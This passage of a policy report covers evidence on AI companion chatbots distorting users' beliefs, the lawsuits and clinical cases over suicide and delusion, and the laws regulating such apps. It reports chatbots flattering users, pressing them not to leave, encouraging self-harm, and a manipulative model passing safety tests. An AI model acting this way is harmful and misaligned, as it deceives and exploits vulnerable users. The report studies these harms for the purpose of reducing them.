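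The belief may also have existed before the conversation. Claude most often distorted people's view of reality by agreeing with what they already believed, and users commonly sought that agreement and built on it. A man who arrives convinced that his neighbours are spying on him may leave more convinced, but the transcript can't show what he would have believed a month later without Claude.

The researchers estimate that, at these rates, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort the user's view of reality. One troubled person might have 20 of those conversations, so the number of people affected could be lower. The estimate also assumes that people use other chatbots as they use Claude, where about 40 per cent of conversations concern software development. Moderate or severe potential for disempowerment appeared in about 8 per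 cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1 per cent of those on software. A companion app, where people mostly talk about themselves, could have a much higher rate.

The problem may be growing. Among conversations that users had rated, moderate or severe potential for disempowerment became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025. Possible causes include newer models, a change in which users give ratings, and users trusting AI with more personal matters. Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average, as one would expect if users tend to approve of flattery.

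### What the lawsuits allege

Lawsuits describe individual cases in much more detail than any survey. They can also make public chat logs that a company would otherwise keep private. But a complaint contains one side's allegations, and many cases end before a court decides whether they are true.

The best-known case against Character.AI concerns Sewell Setzer III, who was 14 when he died by suicide in 2024. His mother sued that year, alleging that his conversations with one of its chatbots had contributed to his death. She also sued Google, which had rehired the company's founders. Character.AI argued that the right to free speech protected its chatbot's words. In May 2025 a judge allowed most of the case to continue, without deciding whether the claims were true. Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle this case and several other families' cases, so no jury will decide what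 caused Sewell's death. The settlements are not findings of fault, and companies settle weak claims as well as strong ones.

In *Raine v. OpenAI*, the parents of Adam Raine, who died at 16 in April 2025, allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thinking and discouraged him from confiding in them. OpenAI denied responsibility that November. It said that Adam had bypassed its safeguards and had suicidal thoughts before he used ChatGPT, and that the chatbot had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. Both accounts of the chatbot could be accurate, since a model can recommend a helpline in one reply and give a dangerous answer in the next. OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* that its safeguards could break down in long conversations. This makes such failures more plausible, but doesn't establish what caused Adam's death.

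Kentucky's attorney general sued Character.AI in January 2026 and in October released passages of the complaint that had been blacked out. Oberoi (2026), in *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges*, describes several exchanges from 2025. In one, a chatbot insulted a user who was worried about their weight and recommended starving for a week or two. In another, it encouraged a user who was thinking about self-harm. The complaint says some of the users were children but doesn't give their ages, and the circumstances of the chats are unclear. Character.AI has since restricted minors' chats and added tools for users in crisis, and Oberoi could not reproduce the behaviour. The case was still open when he wrote in October.

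On 14 October 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the states share lawyers and that large parts of the complaints are identical. The states mainly allege that OpenAI claimed its products were safe when they were harmful. The alleged harms include encouraging paranoia, giving dangerous medical advice, and helping people hurt themselves or others. The states also allege that OpenAI used flattery and imitation of human emotion to make users dependent, and that it collected children's data without proper consent.

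OpenAI replied that ChatGPT already has protections for children and that it would keep improving them, according to WDBO's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026). The company said that nearly nine in ten teenagers who use ChatGPT do so for learning, information, skills or productivity, and that teenagers spend an average of less than 15 minutes a day on it. That average could still include a few very heavy users. If 95 teenagers spent five minutes a day on ChatGPT and five others spent three hours, the average would be under 14 minutes.

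The states are suing OpenAI mainly under consumer protection laws, so a court could find that the company misled parents about safety without deciding whether ChatGPT caused any particular death or injury. The private cases address causation more directly. Tech Justice Law, a litigation and advocacy group, filed four more of these in San Francisco on the same day. It had already filed a dozen with other lawyers, and California's courts have grouped many of those into a single proceeding, where they may make findings on several deaths and injuries together.

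The number of lawsuits is a poor measure of the number of people harmed. Many families would never think to look at a dead relative's chats, or could not face a trial. Others may sue over a death that the chatbot did nothing to cause. A civil court also only has to find that a claim is more likely true than not, a lower standard than most scientists would accept.

### What clinicians have seen

Psychiatrists can examine a patient's medical history, sleep and drug use, which a court or a company may not know about. In 2025, Joseph Pierre and colleagues in San Francisco published a case report about a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis who came to believe that she could communicate with her dead brother through a chatbot. The chatbot had told her she wasn't crazy. She had also been sleeping very little and taking prescribed stimulants, either of which can contribute to psychosis.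 The doctors could see how the chatbot had encouraged the delusion, but could not separate its effect from those of the sleep loss and stimulants.

Researchers in Denmark searched for such cases more systematically, checking the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients for mentions of chatbots. They found 38 patients whom chatbot use might have harmed, most commonly by worsening delusions. One of the researchers, the psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard, had warned in 2023 that chatbots might feed delusions.

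Thirty-eight in 54,000 is about 7 in 10,000, but this is not a rate of harm among chatbot users. All of the patients were already receiving psychiatric care, and many may never have used a chatbot. Doctors would have recorded chatbot use only if they asked about it or the patient mentioned it. The records do show that doctors are seeing the pattern in ordinary practice, outside the lawsuits and news stories that first drew attention to it.

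Some clinical details are better evidence than others of whether a chatbot caused a patient's delusions. If the delusions began before the first chat, the chatbot can't have started them, though it may have made them worse. If they fade when the patient stops using the chatbot and return when she starts again, the chatbot is more likely to be a cause. Even then, the cause is uncertain, because patients often start medication when they stop using the chatbot, and they may return to it because they are already relapsing.

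### What it would take to state a rate

Suppose that in one year 60 of every 100,000 heavy chatbot users are hospitalized with psychosis, compared with 50 of every 100,000 similar people who don't use chatbots. If nothing else explained the difference, heavy use would account for 10 extra cases per 100,000. With 20 million heavy users, that would be 2,000 people a year.

Researchers would need to follow about 860,000 people in each group for a year to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference that small. No trial of chatbots has come close to that size. AI companies have enough users, but they don't know who ends up in hospital. Health services have that information, but they usually don't know how the patients used chatbots.

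A comparison like this would also show only the net effect. If a chatbot caused 30 crises per 100,000 users and prevented 20, the study would find a net increase of 10. Three per cent of the students who used Replika said the app had stopped them from thinking about suicide, which suggests that prevented crises could be a real part of the total. Crises prevented in other users would be little comfort to a parent whose child was harmed, and researchers would still need chat logs and clinical histories to find out how the harm occurred.

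Companies could supply some of the missing data now by reporting how many different people their detectors flag in a year, how often clinicians confirm the flags, and how many of those people received a reply that broke the company's rules. With users' consent, they could also let independent researchers link records of chatbot use to hospital records. When a company introduces a safeguard in one country before another, researchers could check whether hospital admissions among its users fall there first.

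A smaller study could ask about 300 people in hospital with a first episode of psychosis for their chat logs, and ask the same of 300 people of similar age and background who were there for something unrelated, such as a broken leg. If 30 per cent of the psychosis patients and 20 per cent of the others had talked to a chatbot for hours a day, the odds of heavy use would be about 1.7 times as high among the psychosis patients. A study of this size would have roughly an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference.

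People who are becoming psychotic may also talk to a chatbot more, because they sleep less and avoid their friends. So the researchers would have to compare chatbot use in the months before the first symptoms. Patients may not remember those months accurately, but the chat logs are dated.

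## Which rules and design changes would reduce the harm

Governments are regulating companion chatbots before anyone has good evidence of which rules work. American governors signed 16 chatbot bills in the first seven months of 2026, according to *AI Chatbots* (2026), a review by JCOTS, a technology commission of Virginia's legislature. Most of the bills require a notice that the chatbot is not human, a referral to a crisis line, and extra protection for minors.

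The emphasis on minors is partly political. A White House order in December 2025 discouraged states from regulating AI but exempted child safety, and several states responded by focusing on children. JCOTS also found documented harm among adults.

| Rule | Status on 5 December 2026 | Whom it protects |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, ban on harmful manipulation (Article 5) | Applies since February 2025 | Everyone |
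| New York's companion law | In force since November 2025 | Everyone |
| California's SB 243 | In force since January 2026 | Everyone, with extra rules for minors |
| EU AI Act, duty to disclose that a system is AI (Article 50) | Applies since August 2026 | Everyone |
| Washington's HB 2225 and Oregon's SB 1546 | Take effect on 1 January 2027 | Everyone, with extra rules for minors |
| California's SB 1119 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027, with most duties from 1 July | Minors |

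Congress had passed no chatbot law by August 2026, when JCOTS published its review. Any bill still pending will lapse when the new Congress meets in January 2027.

### Notices that the chatbot is not human

New York requires companion apps to tell users that they are not talking to a person, at the start and every three hours after that. California's SB 243 requires a notice only if a reasonable person might mistake the chatbot for a human. If a company knows that a user is a minor, the California law also requires it to say that the user is talking to AI and to remind them every three hours to take a break. The EU requires a notice unless it is obvious that the user is talking to AI.

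Legislators like notices because they cost little and take nothing away from users. But most companion users already know they are talking to software, and knowing this does little to protect them. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, flattery distorted people's judgement just as much when they knew the advice came from an AI. Gallegos and colleagues found in 2025 that labelling policy arguments as AI-written made them no less persuasive to about 1,600 Americans.

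Telling users that they are talking to an AI can also reduce the benefit of the conversation. In a 2024 study by Yin, Jia and Wakslak, AI-written replies made people feel more heard than human-written ones, but people felt less heard when they believed a reply came from AI. Public-health researchers Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argue that repeated reminders could distress isolated users by emphasizing that their companion can't share their world. Their worry is reasonable, but it is based on related research, not on a trial of reminders in companion apps.

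The three-hour interval is also too long for most people. A typical Character.AI user, who averages two hours a day, would never have seen the reminder.

A notice about the company's interests might help more. The most effective farewell tactic in De Freitas's study worked less well on people who saw an intent to manipulate them. The notice could read "This app earns more if you stay," which a user may not know. But labels on sponsored books barely reduced the chatbots' sales in the experiment by Salvi and colleagues, so such a notice may fail against a persuasive chatbot.

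### Age limits

In October 2025 Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s. It first limited them to two hours a day, then ended their access in November. The GUARD Act would impose a similar ban on every AI companion in the United States.

California has twice chosen not to ban companion chatbots for minors. In 2025 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have kept chatbots from minors unless companies could ensure that the chatbots would not engage in sexual conversations or encourage self-harm (Associated Press, *California governor signs laws aimed at protecting kids*, 2026). No company can guarantee what a language model will write, and Newsom objected that the bill could amount to a ban. In September 2026 he signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine, which lets children use companion chatbots under restrictions. OpenAI supported the law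 (Lecher, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, 2026).

The law defines a companion chatbot by what the system can do, so it probably also covers some general assistants, according to *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026). A company has to find out each user's age or give everyone the protections meant for children. On a phone, it will mostly rely on a signal from the operating system, which asks for the user's age when someone sets up the device. This resembles the approach Ambrose favours. Most adults won't need to show identification, but the signal will be wrong if someone entered the wrong age.

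Under California's proposed regulations, websites could not accept a user's own statement of age. They could use facial analysis, government identification, or cryptographic methods that prove a user is an adult without revealing anything else. Suppose an app has 9 million adult users and 1 million children, and its facial check misclassifies 5 per cent of the adults as minors and 10 per cent of the children as adults. About 450,000 adults would have to show a document or lose access, and 100,000 children would get in.

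Those documents then become a target for thieves. In October 2025 the chat service Discord said that hackers might have obtained images of identity documents that about 70,000 users had submitted to prove their age. The cryptographic methods would avoid most of this risk.

Weak age checks are easy to evade. DIGILAW Clinique, a law clinic at SciencesPo in Paris, and BEUC, the European consumers' organisation, tested three services between December 2025 and January 2026. Character.AI and Snapchat's My AI rejected a user who gave too low an age, then accepted the same email address with a higher one, though getting round Character.AI's block took an extra step. Replika blocked the address permanently. It was also the only service that asked testers to confirm their age when they hinted during a chat that they were younger than they had claimed.

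Even a perfect age check would only keep children out of the services that use it. Some teenagers would move to an app with weaker checks, and others would lose a companion they were attached to. Nobody has published a good measurement of what happened to Character.AI's younger users after the ban.

### Bans on particular practices

Article 5 of the EU AI Act is the broadest ban on AI manipulation. To break its main rule, a system has to meet four conditions:

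1. It uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
2. Their objective or effect is to distort someone's behaviour materially, by impairing the person's ability to make an informed decision.
3. The person makes a decision that they would not otherwise have made.
4. The decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

If Joan's companion begs her not to log off and she stays for ten minutes, the first three conditions may be met, but ten minutes is not a significant harm. A year of such pleas might leave her dependent on the app, which could qualify. A regulator could act sooner, because likely harm is enough, but it would need evidence that such pleas tend to cause dependence. The article also covers harm to a group of people, though it is unclear whether that lets a regulator add up small losses across a million users.

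The words "objective or effect" mean a regulator doesn't have to prove what the company wanted. According to the clinic, the European Commission's guidelines tie the word "purposefully" to the product's intended use rather than to the developer's state of mind, although the word seems to require intent. A companion that learned to plead from romance novels is still a hard case, because pleading may not be part of its intended use. The clinic argues that a company should install safeguards to keep its product to its intended use.

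The clinic mainly objects to the harm threshold, which it says indirectly allows manipulation up to a certain point. Its summary goes too far in suggesting that the threshold often excludes psychological harm, because its own analysis concludes that Article 5 covers such harm if it is serious enough. A second rule in the article bans exploiting people's vulnerabilities, but only those due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. It doesn't cover loneliness or grief, although companion apps appeal most to lonely or bereaved people.

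California's SB 1119 takes a more specific approach. GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) reproduces the signed text, which lists what companies must take reasonable measures to prevent a chatbot from doing with a child. For example, it should not:

- discourage the child from taking breaks, or suggest that the child needs to return often
- claim to be conscious or to have emotions
- express romantic interest
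- ask for gifts or purchases as a way to keep the relationship going
- flatter the child excessively
- encourage the child to rely on it for emotional support.

None of these items mentions the company's intent or requires proof of harm. An outsider can open an account, say goodbye 200 times and count the replies that break the rule, much as the farewell audit did. That makes the list much easier to enforce than Article 5, though "reasonable measures" leaves companies some room for error. Some items are vague. A company that fears a lawsuit could treat any sympathetic reply to an unhappy child as encouraging reliance, and end the conversation early. To limit this, the law expressly allows information about abuse, bullying and other dangers.

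Washington and Oregon will also restrict manipulative ways of keeping minors engaged, which SB 243 did not do, according to Morgan Lewis' *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (2026). California's list applies from July 2027. The signed text appears to repeal SB 243's rules for minors in January, including the break reminders and the limits on sexual content. If so, minors in California will have less protection than they do now for the six months before the list applies.

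China's approach covers adults too. The December 2025 draft of its rules on human-like AI services would forbid companies to obstruct users who want to leave, and would require them to remind people to pause after two hours of continuous use. Companies would also have to watch for signs of emotional dependence and intervene, which would require them to monitor users' feelings continuously, and the state might demand the records. A rule against obstructing exits avoids this privacy risk because a company can test how its chatbot responds to goodbyes without reading anyone's chats.

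### Limits on data and a duty of loyalty

In May 2025 Italy's data protection authority fined Luka, the company behind Replika, €5 million. It found that Luka had not identified a legal basis for using people's data, had an inadequate privacy policy and did not check users' ages properly. The fine comes to about 13 cents for each of the roughly 40 million people who have used Replika. It concerned Luka's handling of data, so it did not require the company to change how Replika presses users to stay.

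European law lets companies use sensitive data if the user explicitly consents. Consent doesn't count as free if people can't withdraw it without being put at a disadvantage. The clinic doubts that someone in distress, or under constant pressure from an app's design, can consent. A user who would lose her AI companion by refusing is in a similar position. If regulators took this view, companion apps would need to keep working for people who refuse to let their chats train the model.

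SB 1119 restricts what a company may do with a child's data, even if the child consents. From July 2027, companies may not sell personal information from a child's chats, or use it for much beyond running the service, keeping users safe and meeting legal duties. This restriction starts too late to affect the Character.AI sale. Companies also may not use what a child has said to target adverts, except for interest in a product expressed in the current session, so a teenager who asks about running shoes can still see an advert for them.

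A new California law will extend adults' right to have a business delete their personal data so that it also covers information the business obtained from others, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). But users will have to ask for the deletion.

The legal scholars Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog have proposed a broader remedy, a duty of loyalty for companies that people trust with their data. A lawyer may not use a client's secrets against her, even if she signed a form. Likewise, a chatbot company could not use Joan's loneliness to sell her a more expensive subscription. The duty would cover tactics that no legislator has thought of yet, and it would protect adults as well as children.

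The duty of loyalty is broad, which also makes it hard to enforce. A company could argue that a lonely man needs two hours of conversation a night, and that claim would be hard to disprove in court. Ambrose expects companies to respond to the duty by avoiding difficult subjects. A narrower version would ban specific conflicts of interest, such as using signs of distress to time a sales offer. No one has tested either version on a chatbot company, so the case for a duty of loyalty rests on experience with lawyers, doctors and trustees.

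### Lawsuits and investigations

Liability lets courts respond to harms that no statute lists. In a product-defect case, the plaintiff argues that the chatbot's design was unsafe and caused an injury. The company's intent usually doesn't matter, but the plaintiff has to prove causation, which is very hard after a suicide.

Consumer-protection cases avoid much of that difficulty, because a state only has to show that a company's claims were likely to mislead people. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, alleging that its promotion of ChatGPT led people to think the chatbot had clinical expertise. Calvert (2026), in *Why Regulate Chatbots?*, expects that suit to be a model for other plaintiffs. Pennsylvania's medical board sued Character.AI over "Emilie", a character that presented itself as a "Doctor of Psychiatry". Cases like these can stop false claims of expertise, but people can still become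 dependent on a chatbot that makes no such claims.

The new state laws also differ in who can sue and what they can recover. Under SB 1119, a child who suffers actual harm can sue, or a parent can sue on the child's behalf. Oregon allows people to claim a fixed sum, according to Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026), while Washington requires them to show their actual losses, which a court may triple. A fixed sum helps when the loss is something few people could put a price on, such as a month of bad sleep. In Europe, a revised directive treats software as a product and covers medically recognised psychological damage. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026.

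The threat of liability seems to change what companies do, but slowly and sometimes with bad side effects. In 2026, Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion and strengthen its protections for children to settle a case that states brought in 2023 over addictive features. Character.AI closed open-ended chat to minors while families were suing it. Its legal costs then contributed to its bankruptcy, which put millions of private chats up for sale. A bankrupt company may also have little left to pay the people it harmed.

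The FTC can demand evidence that private plaintiffs struggle to get. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta, Snap and Character.AI, to explain how they had tested the safety of their chatbots as companions and limited the effects on children. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer-protection law. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reports that the agency wants documents on safety incidents, privacy policies and safeguards. If the FTC published what it learned, the 2025 inquiry could reveal much more about emotional dependence than the 2026 one, which seems to be mainly about AI safety in general.

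### Changes to the product

SB 1119 will by default limit a child's account to one hour of conversation at a time and two hours a day, and only a parent will be able to change these limits. JCOTS suggests break reminders every two hours for adults as well, with a summary of the time they have spent.

Research on video games gives reason to doubt that time limits alone will work. After China restricted minors' playing time in 2019, Zendle and colleagues examined records of more than 7 billion hours of play and found no credible evidence that heavy gaming had become less common. Their data did not identify players' ages, so they could have missed a change among children. Time limits would also not help light users who become attached. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, some people came to want the chatbot more while liking it less, even though they used it for no more than ten minutes a day.

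That trial gives better support for a less warm personality, because extra warmth increased attachment without measurably improving well-being. JCOTS suggests that chatbots avoid flattery, imitation of human feeling and romance by default, but that adults be able to turn these features on. This would protect people who never wanted a companion without denying one to those who do. But the people most likely to become dependent may be the first to change the setting.

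SB 1119 also turns off memory for children by default. A chatbot may then forget that a child had trouble at school last week, though the law lets companies keep information they need for the child's safety. Children aged 16 and over can return to a saved conversation if the company doesn't use it to build a lasting profile. The rule will probably limit surveillance more than attachment, since people in the five-day trial by Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues grew close to a chatbot without memory as fast as to one with it.

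The training view supports testing before release. From July 2027, SB 1119 will require a company to assess a new or substantially changed chatbot for risks to children, document its methods and reduce the risks it finds. A company that uses only public tests will have to explain why. This requirement is useful because the manipulative model that Williams and colleagues trained passed common tests for sycophancy and toxic language.

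A good test needs enough different users. If a model manipulates 2 per cent of people, a test with 100 randomly chosen simulated users has a 13 per cent chance of including none of them, and a test with 150 has about a 5 per cent chance. Testing how a model responds to farewells is simpler, because a few hundred replies are enough to show that pressure to stay is rare.

Independent auditors will check companies' compliance by January 2029 and every two years after that. Companies may not make an auditor's fee depend on the result (CalMatters, 2026). Chatbots change much more often than every two years. The law requires an earlier audit before a major change, but only if the company's own assessment finds that the risk to children has increased. OpenAI's early tests of its sycophantic update looked good, so a similar update might not trigger an audit.

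### What each view would choose

People who blame different causes would spend a regulator's limited time differently.

| View | First choice | Main doubt about the other remedies |
|---|---|---|
| The business model causes the harm | A duty of loyalty and limits on adverts based on chats | Companies will weaken any safeguard that costs them money |
| Training causes the harm | Tests before release and a corrected reward | A ban on adverts leaves the model just as eager to please |
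| The harms are overstated | Crisis referrals, parental controls and better research | Age checks and broad duties burden people who are doing well |
| Deliberate misuse is worse | Bans on abusive accounts, control over who can change a prompt, less stored data | Fraudsters will ignore notices and break reminders |

The differences matter most for adults who like their AI companions. A strong duty of loyalty might force a company to discourage a devoted user from spending every evening on its app. Critics of the business model would welcome that, but sceptics would object that the company was overruling an adult about her own life.

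All four could accept a rule that a chatbot must let people leave. When an adult or child clearly says goodbye, the chatbot would have to reply with a brief farewell, without guilt, threats or hints of something left unsaid. If the message is about suicide, an exception would let it offer a crisis line first. The rule would remove one way to profit from attachment, and users could still discuss any subject and keep any relationship they value. Developers could train chatbots to follow it, and outsiders could measure compliance with a few hundred messages. The same test would show whether a new owner had made a popular companion clingier to exploit its users. Flourish already produces farewells without pressure, so the rule is practical.

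The four sides could also agree to keep less data about people in distress, though this would be harder. Deleting old private chats leaves less to sell, steal or use for persuasion. But developers need some of those chats to see where a model failed, and families may need them in court. SB 1119, for example, requires companies to keep records of a child's serious self-harm for at least three years. A workable rule would require companies to keep such records separate from advertising and training, and to delete the rest on a fixed schedule.

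The laws' staggered start dates give researchers a chance to collect better evidence. Washington and Oregon will begin restricting manipulative engagement in January 2027, and California's list applies from July. During those six months, researchers could run the same farewell test from accounts registered to minors in all three states, and ask teenagers in each how much they use companions. If pressure fell only in Washington and Oregon, the rules would probably be the cause. If companies changed their products everywhere at once, the comparison would show no difference even though the rules had worked, so researchers would need to start measuring before January.
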